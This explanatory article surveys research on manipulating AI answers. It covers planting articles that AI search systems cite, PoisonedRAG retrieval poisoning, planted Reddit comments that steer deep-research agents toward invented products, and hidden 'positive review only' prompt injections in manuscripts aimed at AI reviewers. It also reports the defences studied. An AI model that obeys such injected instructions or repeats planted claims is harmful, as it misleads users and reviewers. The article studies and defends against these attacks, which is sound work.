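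*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on the live web. The researchers first asked ten AI search systems 120 questions to see which sites each one cites. Some relied heavily on a few sites. The 20 most-cited sites supplied 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Of each system's ten most-cited sites, six to ten let ordinary users publish.

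In April 2026, the researchers published articles on nine such sites, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu. They covered three topics on each site. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* identifies these as an imaginary "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an imaginary keyboard, and whether AI would replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained invented names or numbers that the researchers could look for in the answers. After checking that the systems did not already produce these details, they asked five questions about each topic every day for a week.

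Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) linked to one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a planted detail. The table counts answers only from the day a system first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Systems that cited an article | Answers linking to an article | Answers containing a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary protocol | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |
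| Imaginary keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |

Counting this way overstates the articles' success, because it leaves out every system that never cited them. If the 1,004 answers were spread evenly over the topics, about 39% of all answers about the protocol linked to an article, compared with 5% for the programmers and 9% for the keyboard.

The keyboard was as new to the web as the protocol, so novelty alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that information about the protocol appeared only in the planted articles, whereas the keyboard questions were about comparisons and buying advice, which can be found on thousands of pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues could not isolate the cause because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

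They then tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products, with one article on each of three sites. Nine of the ten produced at least one link or planted detail, and 32% of the 2,100 answers linked to an article, so the result for the protocol was not a fluke. But these topics also existed only in the planted articles, and the study included no real brands, so it does not show how well a seller could promote a real product.

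An answer may also link to an article without using it. Perplexity linked to the protocol articles in 13 of 35 answers, but none of those 13 contained a planted detail.

### Where to publish, and for how long

The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. For five little-known travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that AI systems often cite and a similar one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. They then added more articles to the other sites. The most successful of those sites needed 20 articles before any system picked one up, and no system picked up any of the 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress site within a week.

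Germain's page was on his own site too, yet it worked within a day. This may be because no other page addressed his question, whereas other people had probably written about the destinations. Search engines may also check an established journalist's site more often than an obscure one. A spammer without such a site would do better to post on sites that AI systems already search, or to add comments to existing pages, which the next section covers.

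Publishing more articles on a frequently cited site may bring more citations, though not in proportion. When the researchers put between one and 20 articles on Sohu, citations rose from 24 for one article to 128 for 20. Each batch covered a different invented topic, so the topics may explain some of the increase. ChatGPT cited none of the articles.

AI assistants can keep citing an article after it is deleted. The researchers took down all 27 of their original articles after 11 days, and citations fell. But Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, kept citing the deleted articles about the protocol until the experiment ended four days later. Stored copies or a search index that was slow to update could explain this.

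### Rewriting a page to get more of the answer

Liu and colleagues wrote their articles to a template with short paragraphs, subheadings, questions with answers, and at least three features meant to suggest authority, such as statistics, quotations or references. The idea of including such features came from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing or arranging web content so that AI answers mention or cite it.

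Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer relies on a page:

visibility = words in sentences that cite the page / words in the whole answer

If a 200-word answer has 40 words in sentences that cite a page, the page's visibility is 20%. A sentence that cites two pages counts half for each. The version used for the main results also gives less weight to later sentences, since readers are less likely to reach them.

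For each of about 1,000 test questions, the researchers fetched Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages, and generated the answer again.

| Change to the page | Average visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the writing more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
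| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add search keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

Marketers often quote the best result as "GEO increases visibility by 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects this as a general claim because the figure is the maximum on one measure in one set-up. In absolute terms, the page gained eight percentage points. The page was already among the five the model received, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved. According to the survey, later work found that rewriting can make a page harder to retrieve.

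Pages also compete for visibility, since one can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They see this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large companies, but it would help a spammer with a low-ranked page just as much.

An attacker can also try to influence which product the model chooses. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr studied this "preference manipulation" in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). Liu and colleagues point out that such studies start with a page the model can already see, so they don't address how the attacker gets the model to see it.

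The same applies to a newer test in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, all describing a product with the same specifications. One page had the original text, and the other five had versions rewritten by different GEO methods. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six web addresses and asked for a ranking. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time.

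A method called CORE has a language model rank competing texts, revises its own text in response, and repeats the process. Its text came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini. In this experiment, CORE also got extra rounds of feedback from ChatGPT itself. Reversing the order of the page addresses changed its success rate on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%.

But text optimized for some models can rank poorly with another. Kong and colleagues also gave the descriptions and reviews directly to several models without web access. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked CORE's version last on average, and ranked the original first more often than any other version. A seller who does not know which system a customer will use could lose sales by optimizing for the wrong one.

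### Companies that rank themselves first

Germain's page imitated a common marketing tactic. In Search Engine Journal's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down On Self-Promotional Listicles?*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes companies that publish lists of the best firms or products in their field and put themselves at the top. When she searched for "best content marketing agencies", Google's AI Overview recommended agencies and cited their own lists. Some companies also agree to list each other. Many put the current year in the title, because ChatGPT adds it to some of its searches to find recent pages.

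A small industry can be a data void, because the companies in it may have written most of the pages that compare them. A chatbot asked for the five best agencies can also copy a ranked list more easily than it can work one out from 20 websites.

Ray says these lists have influenced both search rankings and AI answers. She is a practitioner judging from examples, so her account doesn't show how often the lists work. In February 2026, she also pointed to affected websites as possible signs that Google had begun to act against the tactic. A fall in rankings wouldn't prove this by itself, because a site can fall for many other reasons.

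Companies can also pay someone else to get them into AI answers. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms that advertise such services, with English-language providers charging from $29 to $2,500 a month. The firms' claims about their results and client numbers are unverified. The researchers tested a Chinese provider by paying it $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated planted details. The service worked in this test, but a single purchase on a subject with no competition doesn't show that it usually works.

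### Google's rule

On 15 May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the opening paragraph of its spam policies as an example of manipulating its search systems. The paragraph's other example, trying to get those systems to rank content highly, was already there.

Google told Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) that it wanted to make clear the policies apply to all of Google Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. eWeek and ForkLog connect the change to the BBC's reporting, though Google's stated reason does not mention it. If Google was already enforcing the rule in February, the rule did not keep Germain's page out of AI Overviews.

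Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from search results, based on automated detection or human review. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google can also remove more of its sections from results or exclude it from features such as Top Stories. The new wording covers AI answers in Google Search. It does not mention the separate Gemini app, which Germain also fooled, and it does not apply to ChatGPT.

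The policy also forbids specific practices, several of which match techniques from earlier sections. These practices include hiding text from human visitors, creating large numbers of pages with little value to users, and buying expired domains to exploit their reputation. Germain published a single, visible page on his own site, which does not clearly fit any of these. The page still falls under the general definition because he wrote it to manipulate AI answers.

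Google prohibits content that outsiders place on a well-regarded site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. This rule probably does not cover articles like those of Liu and colleagues, because it exempts press-release services and sites designed for user posts, where a GEO provider is likely to publish. Such posts can still count as user-generated spam, but Google then has to judge the post itself, because the site is allowed to host outside content.

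It is unclear how much the May change has achieved. Google had released a spam update on 24 March that took 19.5 hours to complete, but PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google did not disclose what kind of spam it targeted. PPC Land also warns that Google has often introduced rules before it could detect violations at scale. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April, before the change, so their results provide only a baseline for the new rule. Kong and colleagues gave the systems the addresses of their pages, which bypasses the step where Google would filter out spam.

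### Where optimization becomes spam

Website owners have good reasons to write with AI systems in mind. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that AI answers reduce the need to visit websites and give small businesses little control over how their content appears. Soldat's *SEO Roundup* cites an estimate that 68% of Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click. The estimate comes from SparkToro, a company that serves marketers. AI doesn't account for all of these searches, since some people find what they need in an ordinary search result or give up. But a business that gets fewer visitors has more reason to care about how it is described in AI answers.

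Some optimization also helps users. If a museum states its Monday opening hours in a plain sentence so that chatbots get them right, it is trying to change an AI answer, but the person asking gets the information they wanted. Ferrara's definition of spam excludes this because it covers only unsolicited or undesired content.

Adding statistics can improve a page, as when a hotel replaces "close to the station" with "400 metres from the station" and the distance is right. But a language model told to add numbers may invent them. Kong and colleagues used an automated checker to compare each rewritten description with the product's specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method for numbers that the specifications contradicted or did not support. It flagged six of the 320 descriptions from the other four methods. In one of Aggarwal and colleagues' examples,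 an edit added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots, with no source given, and raised the article's visibility by 65.5%.

Fact-checking would not resolve the problem of self-ranking lists, because "best" is an opinion. Ray calls the lists a grey area. Companies that publish them often claim extensive research, but she finds it implausible that an agency has hired and evaluated all the competitors it ranks below itself. The lists would mislead fewer people if companies stated plainly who wrote them and how they chose the rankings. Google already has a similar disclosure rule for paid links, which it accepts if the site's code marks them as sponsored.

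For everything else, Google has to judge why someone created a page, which the text alone may not reveal. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that suddenly change subject, near-identical posts on several sites, and new pages that AI systems cite unusually quickly. This could help a company decide which pages to review, but the researchers have not tested how often these signs would flag an honest business that had just launched a product.

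## Planted comments on pages that research agents read

If AI systems don't read a spammer's own website, the spammer can add a sentence to a page they already use, such as a popular Reddit thread. The most likely targets are deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with citations. In a 2026 simulation with three such agents, a planted sentence of about 13 words got made-up products and services into 22% to 37% of their reports. Earlier research achieved more than 90%, but it let the attacker put text directly into the collection of documents that the system searched.

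### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked question-answering systems that search a fixed collection of documents. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched material.) In such a system, a program called a retriever converts the question Q and each text T in the collection into lists of numbers, then scores how similar they are:

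score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T produce the lists of numbers, and Sim measures how close two lists are. Texts about similar subjects get similar numbers. The system gives the model the highest-scoring texts (five in the main experiments).

Planted text therefore has to score highly enough for the system to retrieve it, and it has to make the model give the attacker's answer. A copy of the question would be retrieved, but it wouldn't make the model give that answer because it doesn't contain it.

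Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts. They had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words that stated the false answer as fact, and had it try again if a model that read only this passage gave a different answer. One to three attempts were usually enough. They then put the question in front of the passage to raise its score. To make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, for example, the planted text would start with the question of who runs OpenAI, followed by a made-up account of Cook's move there from Apple.

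The researchers took 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Systems using Google's PaLM 2 model gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three datasets. On the first dataset, the rate fell to 3% when the planted texts contained only the question, even though the system always retrieved them. The rate was 69% when they contained only the false passage, because the system retrieved only about half of them.

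These conditions favoured the attacker. Five planted texts could fill all five places in the model's reading material, leaving no true text to contradict them. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five texts, and it was also lower, at 72%, 58% and 52%, for an agent that chose its own searches. Rewording the question before the search reduced the rate on the first dataset only from 97% to 87%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted text per question.

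The attacker's main advantage was being able to write to the document store. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a malicious website or work inside the company that owns the store. But most spammers cannot access a company's private files, and although they can publish on the open web, they cannot make a search engine return their page.

### Why many searches lead to the same threads

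*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) drops the assumption that the attacker can write to the document store. Its attacker can only do what any member of the public can, such as comment on a Reddit thread or edit a Wikipedia article. This attacker cannot see the agent's instructions or choose its searches, but can search for the same topic on Google and note which pages keep appearing.

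The researchers tested three openly available agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service, which dating apps suit divorced men over 50, and where to eat Mexican food near Austin. Each topic had 11 to 33 questions, most of them rewordings of one another. The researchers chose topics on which people often seek advice from online communities and on which a false recommendation could do harm, so the results do not represent web searches in general.

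They call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two different questions on the same topic. We can measure how useful a page is to a spammer by its recurrence rate:

recurrence rate = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / questions on the topic

If a thread comes up for 10 of a topic's 20 questions, its rate is 50%, so one comment there could affect half of the reports on that topic.

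The same thread often recurs in search results because one long discussion can match many searches. An agent asked how to cancel Xfinity might search separately for the cancellation fee, the phone number and how to return a router. A thread in which customers complain about all three could appear in each set of results. Another user's question might lead to differently worded searches that still return the same thread.

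All three agents used Google's results, in which Reddit is prominent. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), an analysis in late 2024 found Reddit in the results for 97.5% of product-review searches. Earlier in 2024, Google made a deal with Reddit, reportedly worth about $60 million a year, that covered AI training and more prominent display of Reddit content in search.

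| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| User-generated pages, as a share of all pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Reddit's share of the user-generated pages | 70.7% | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Recurring user-generated pages | 54 | 163 | 40 |

Each agent found recurring user-generated pages for at least 10 of the 11 topics. Cancelling Xfinity had the most, with 48 in STORM alone, while weight-loss supplements had one in STORM and none in the other two agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate the results for weight loss. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so a single comment on one of those pages could influence both agents.

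An agent may retrieve a page repeatedly in one set of runs but not in the next. OmniThink initially retrieved the same video for all 11 questions about which of two vacuum cleaners is better. When the researchers later ran the attack on the page OmniThink had retrieved most often for that topic, OmniThink didn't retrieve that page in any run.

### From retrieval to recommendation

To avoid putting false recommendations on the live web, the researchers built a program called GEOSTORM that intercepts an agent's search results. If the results include a page the attacker has chosen, the program adds the planted text to that page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The agents worked from snippets because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to fetch pages.

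For each topic, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a passage promoting an invented product or service, rewrote it to attract citations, and shortened it to about 13 words. One planted sentence called the invented app SilverPath "the top dating app for divorced men over 50". Co-STORM's report then presented SilverPath as the top choice and cited the Reddit thread.

In this test, the attacker's instructions for the rewriting step contained 80% of the questions on the topic, and according to the paper's appendix, the instructions for the first draft contained all of them. A real spammer would have to guess how people word their questions, though guesses may be good enough for a subject such as cancelling an internet contract.

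Zhang and colleagues separate retrieval from its effect on the report. They call it exposure when an agent retrieves a targeted page with the planted text. No report named an invented product without exposure, so

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

Co-STORM retrieved the targeted page in 60.6% of runs, and 50.6% of the reports from those runs named the invented product, so the attack succeeded in 30.7% of all runs. The table shows the results when the attacker targeted one page per topic.

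| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page, all runs | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report cited the page, given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Report named the product, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's summary gives only the conditional range, 38% to 51%, which overstates how often the attack worked. Over all runs, STORM named the invented products more often than Co-STORM because it runs more searches and so comes across the targeted page more often. The conditional figures leave out this difference and make Co-STORM look the most vulnerable.

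The agents differ in what they do with a page after retrieving it. Co-STORM, in which several AI agents discuss the question, puts every snippet into its notes without checking the content. STORM questions its sources from three perspectives in three rounds each, and each round may or may not use the planted text. OmniThink divides what it retrieves into chunks of up to about 1,000 characters and keeps only the three most similar to each section of the report. The researchers credit this last step for OmniThink's greater resistance. However, the step selects for relevance rather than truth, so it should offer little protection against a false sentence that closely matches a section's subject.

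Targeting the three most frequently retrieved pages instead of one raised the share of all reports that named the product to 40.9% for Co-STORM, 45.8% for STORM and 32.8% for OmniThink. Targeting a whole subreddit (one of Reddit's topic forums) raised STORM's share to 51.4% but lowered OmniThink's to 20.0%, even though OmniThink was exposed in 86.4% of runs.

All these figures depend on the planted comment appearing in the search snippet. A real search engine shows only part of a page and might leave out a new comment at the bottom of a long thread. The comment would also have to stay online until the search engine updated its copy of the page. The researchers did not measure how often moderators would delete it first.

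### Topic, length and full threads

The attack worked much better on some topics than others. These are the shares of reports that named the invented product when the attacker targeted one page and the agent saw the planted comment.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 67% | 100% | 45% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| Dating apps | 73% | 82% | 40% |
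| Cryptocurrency investments | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| Comparing two vacuum cleaners | 14% | 18% | No exposure |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can easily add an unknown roadside assistance company to a list of alternatives but is more likely to leave out an unknown cryptocurrency. A question about two named vacuum cleaners also leaves little room for a third product. But each topic had few questions, so chance may explain some of the differences. In two tests of Co-STORM on cancelling Xfinity, both with about 13 planted words, 41% of exposed reports named the invented service in one test and 72% in the other.

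The second of those tests was part of an experiment on the length of the planted text, which used only the Xfinity topic. With about 8 planted words, Co-STORM cited the page whenever it retrieved it, but named the service in only 15% of those reports. With about 21 words, it named the service in all of them. STORM's rate rose from 43% with 8 words to 89% with 21, then fell to 76% with 131. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length, probably because a longer text does not help if the agent discards the chunk that contains it.

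In an interview for 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing to a language model if it closely resembles the question. PoisonedRAG similarly put the question at the start of each planted text, but did so to get the text retrieved. The Cornell Tech team varied the length of their text, not its similarity to the question, so their results do not directly test Triedman's explanation. Zhang added that the models give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as an article on a government website.

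When a system reads the whole thread, the planted text competes with much more other text. To test this, the researchers added about 130 planted words to the end of full threads from a Reddit archive, which were typically about 1,000 words long. They targeted three pages per topic, so the fair comparison is with the snippet attack on three pages.

| Report named the product | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
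|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, all runs | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Full threads, all runs | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |
| Snippets, given exposure | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Full threads, given exposure | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |

Full threads reduced the attack's overall success by a third to a half. Zhang and colleagues describe a smaller reduction because they compare these results with the snippet attack on one page. Still, the planted words made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved and were in the least favourable position. A spammer could move the comment nearer the top by upvoting it from fake accounts.

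### Supplements and the subreddit that changed its rules

The researchers ran a separate test on health advice, using Co-STORM and search snippets. They collected posts from Reddit forums on supplements, peptides and biohacking in which people asked whether to take particular substances. Most of the substances were not approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Rewording the posts and removing near-duplicates left 460 questions. The planted text described the substance in the question as disappointing and a nonexistent compound as more effective.

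Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the fake compound in 46 reports, which is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those where it had retrieved the text. The overall rate was lower than in the main experiment mainly because these questions were more varied, so the planted text came up less often. The rate might have been lower still with questions from another source, since a question based on a Reddit post is probably more likely to lead back to Reddit.

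In one report, the agent mixed the planted claim with real data. It had found user reviews of an existing drug, 19% of which called the drug less effective. The agent then wrote that some of these dissatisfied users had switched to the fake compound. This would look to a reader like a finding from patient reviews, but its only source was one invented comment.

Zhang and colleagues added this test after learning that moderators were already dealing with spam aimed at AI systems. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved these discussions into weekly threads. They explained that "companies are using us for AEO" (AI-engine optimization, another name for GEO), according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google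 AI Search*. They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

One moderator described how an agency starts its own thread instead of adding a comment to an old one. The agency posts a broad question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype, because many members will have an opinion. Once the thread is popular, the agency adds comments that mention its client's brand. According to PPC Land, some marketers first "warm up" an account by posting about unrelated subjects, so that it escapes spam filters and moderators when it starts to advertise. Others pay real people to post.

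Moderators had trouble telling these posts from sincere ones. The r/biohackers team relied on recognising patterns and worried about punishing honest members. Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can hardly ban someone from recommending a good restaurant just because the comment might influence a language model. Weekly threads give moderators fewer places to watch, but recommendations in older threads remain, and AI systems can still retrieve them.

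Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. That check would not stop someone a company pays to post. Google's rule against manipulating AI answers is also hard to apply here because, as Search Engine Journal notes, the person who started a thread may have had nothing to do with the planted comment.

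The moderators' account is good evidence that companies are trying to influence AI answers through Reddit. It does not show how often they succeed, since the moderators could see the posts but not the chatbots' answers to other people.

### Would this work on commercial agents?

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports in these experiments. A newer model might be better at noticing that only one Reddit comment mentions a product, or better at working that comment smoothly into a report. We cannot tell which from these results.

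The researchers asked OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research the same 176 questions and examined the citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). The researchers did not attack any commercial agent, because they could not intercept its searches and considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web.

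Gemini cites pages that a spammer could add to. It cited 102 recurring user-generated pages, at least one in every topic, and cited one video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 different questions. This does not show that Gemini would repeat a planted comment, because it may screen pages in ways the open agents do not, and it may not read the comments on a video.

OpenAI's agent appears much less exposed, but it may retrieve user-generated pages without citing them. An agent can also take an idea from a page and cite another source for it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues in which the share of cited sources that outsiders could easily change varied from 7% to 30% among GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

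The live-web experiment by Liu and colleagues tested commercial assistants, but it used new articles rather than comments, mostly on subjects that no other page covered. Nobody has yet measured how often a commercial research agent repeats a single comment planted in an established thread about real products.

### Three defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reading sites that anyone can write on. The researchers blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM, including Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and Quora, and asked all 176 questions again. The agent did not search for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5.

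| | Without blocking | With blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of report | 547 words | 514 words |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Quality score from an AI grader (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The measured loss of quality is very small, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of their defences stops the attack without making reports worse. They argue that the quality score mainly reflects how well the model writes, and that neither measure captures the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since someone cancelling a contract may learn more from other customers than from the company's website. But the experiment didn't ask users which reports they preferred, so it doesn't show how much they would lose. A list of eight platforms also misses many places where the public can post, such as Xfinity's own customer forum, which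 the agents cited.

Another defence is to have a language model check each text before the agent uses it. Checking every user-generated snippet would add an estimated 7% to 11% to the agent's model calls, and checking every page would add an estimated 33% to 61%. The researchers do not report how many planted snippets such a check would catch or how many honest recommendations it would discard.

They did test three automatic measures of fluency, including perplexity. The planted snippets were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter for garbled text would remove the wrong ones. Filtering out the most fluent text instead would not help much, and would also discard many well-written comments. Given one planted and one ordinary snippet at random, choosing the more fluent one by perplexity would find the planted one only 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zou and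 colleagues had found the same problem with PoisonedRAG, whose planted texts were mostly fluent GPT-4 prose.

The last defence they examined was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. The researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with one that the same agent had written on the same question without planted text. For Co-STORM, the average similarity was 0.857, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.723 for two clean reports on different questions from the same topic. The attack had changed a sentence or two and left the rest much as it was, so the report's overall content and style did not reveal the manipulation.

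This test shows that a broad comparison of meaning is a poor detector, but other checks of a report might still work. A company could check whether more than one independent source supports each recommendation, or have the system answer from each source separately, which a later section covers. But such a check would also reject a good new restaurant that only one person has reviewed.

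## Hidden text aimed at AI reviewers and screeners

Planted text can give a model false evidence, as a Reddit comment can for a research agent, or instruct it what to conclude. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research manuscripts contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. In later tests, such instructions raised most of the low ratings that some models gave but hardly affected other models' ratings. Conference organisers have since banned such instructions, though they use hidden text themselves to catch reviewers who rely on AI. About 1% of the CVs in a large sample also contained hidden text, mostly keywords rather than instructions.

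### Seventeen manuscripts

Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference asks other researchers to judge it, a process called peer review. Many authors post their manuscripts on arXiv, a public website, before the review is over. According to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), the 17 manuscripts were on arXiv, and their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The institutions included Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science.

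The instructions were one to three sentences long. Some told AI tools to "give a positive review only", and one asked them to recommend the paper for its "exceptional novelty". The authors hid the instructions from human readers by using white text or extremely small type.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for such phrases on 7 July and found them in 18 papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention. Seven papers used exactly the same words, which suggests authors copied from one another.

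Lin found no cases on four other manuscript sites or among published papers. But this kind of search finds hidden text only if it uses familiar phrases and is still in the public version. An author could hide text in the copy sent to a conference and remove it before posting the paper online.

A KAIST professor who co-wrote one of the papers told Nikkei that the hidden text was inappropriate and that the paper, which was due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. KAIST said it had not known about the practice, did not tolerate it, and would set guidelines on the use of AI. A Waseda professor defended the hidden text in another paper as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

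### Was it a trap?

The Waseda professor argues that the hidden text affects only reviewers who break the rules, because people normally can't see it and many conferences forbid reviewers to evaluate papers with AI.

But a hidden instruction works as a trap only if it exposes reviewers who use a chatbot. If a chatbot obeys an instruction to praise the paper, the author receives a glowing review that an impressed human could also have written. The author can't prove that the reviewer cheated and has a good reason not to complain. Lin points out that a real trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as a request to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions to praise the paper or recommend accepting it.

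A reviewer's misconduct also doesn't excuse the author's. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares the hidden text to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. And the defence makes no sense where the rules allow reviewers to use AI. The publisher Springer Nature, for example, permits it in parts of the review process.

Some authors may still have believed they were setting a trap, or copied the text without much thought, so Lin calls the practice "questionable", a label that doesn't depend on proving what each author intended.

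### One stream of text

Suppose a reviewer uploads a manuscript to a chatbot and asks for a review. The software typically extracts the words from the file and ignores their colour and size. It then combines them with the other text the model needs:

input = developer's instructions + reviewer's request + text of the manuscript

The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens. It was trained to follow instructions, and a sentence in the manuscript calling for a positive review looks like one. The model cannot reliably distinguish the author's text from the reviewer's. A later section covers developers' attempts to separate instructions from data.

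Hiding an instruction helps keep the reviewer from noticing it. It does not make the instruction more persuasive to the model, which would also receive it if it were visible. Software that looks at page images instead of extracting the text may miss white text altogether.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. They classified the possible attacks and demonstrated some on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. Their central point was that when an application feeds outside documents to a model, strangers can influence what the application does for its users. The danger is greater if the model can also operate other software.

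Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (2025) reports that the researcher Mark Riedl got Bing to describe him as an expert on time travel in early 2023. It also reports that job applicants hid instructions in CVs before researchers hid them in papers.

### How far the ratings moved

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed the papers with and without a hidden instruction to give only a positive review. The table shows, for each model, the percentage of papers rated below 8 out of 10 without the instruction that were rated 8 or higher with it.

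| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53% | 58% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | <1% | 5% | <1% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also stricter to begin with, so a small increase would have taken few papers to 8. But the instruction raised their ratings for only 7% to 13% of these papers, depending on the conference. Newer models are not always more resistant, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most recent model tested.

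Li and colleagues also report that the instruction softened the written criticism, even from models that didn't change their ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 made fewer negative points in its reviews of 39% of the papers. This is weak evidence, because the measure counts reviews that became less negative without subtracting those that became more negative. GPT-4o-mini made fewer negative points in its reviews of only 21% to 36% of papers, although it was much easier to sway.

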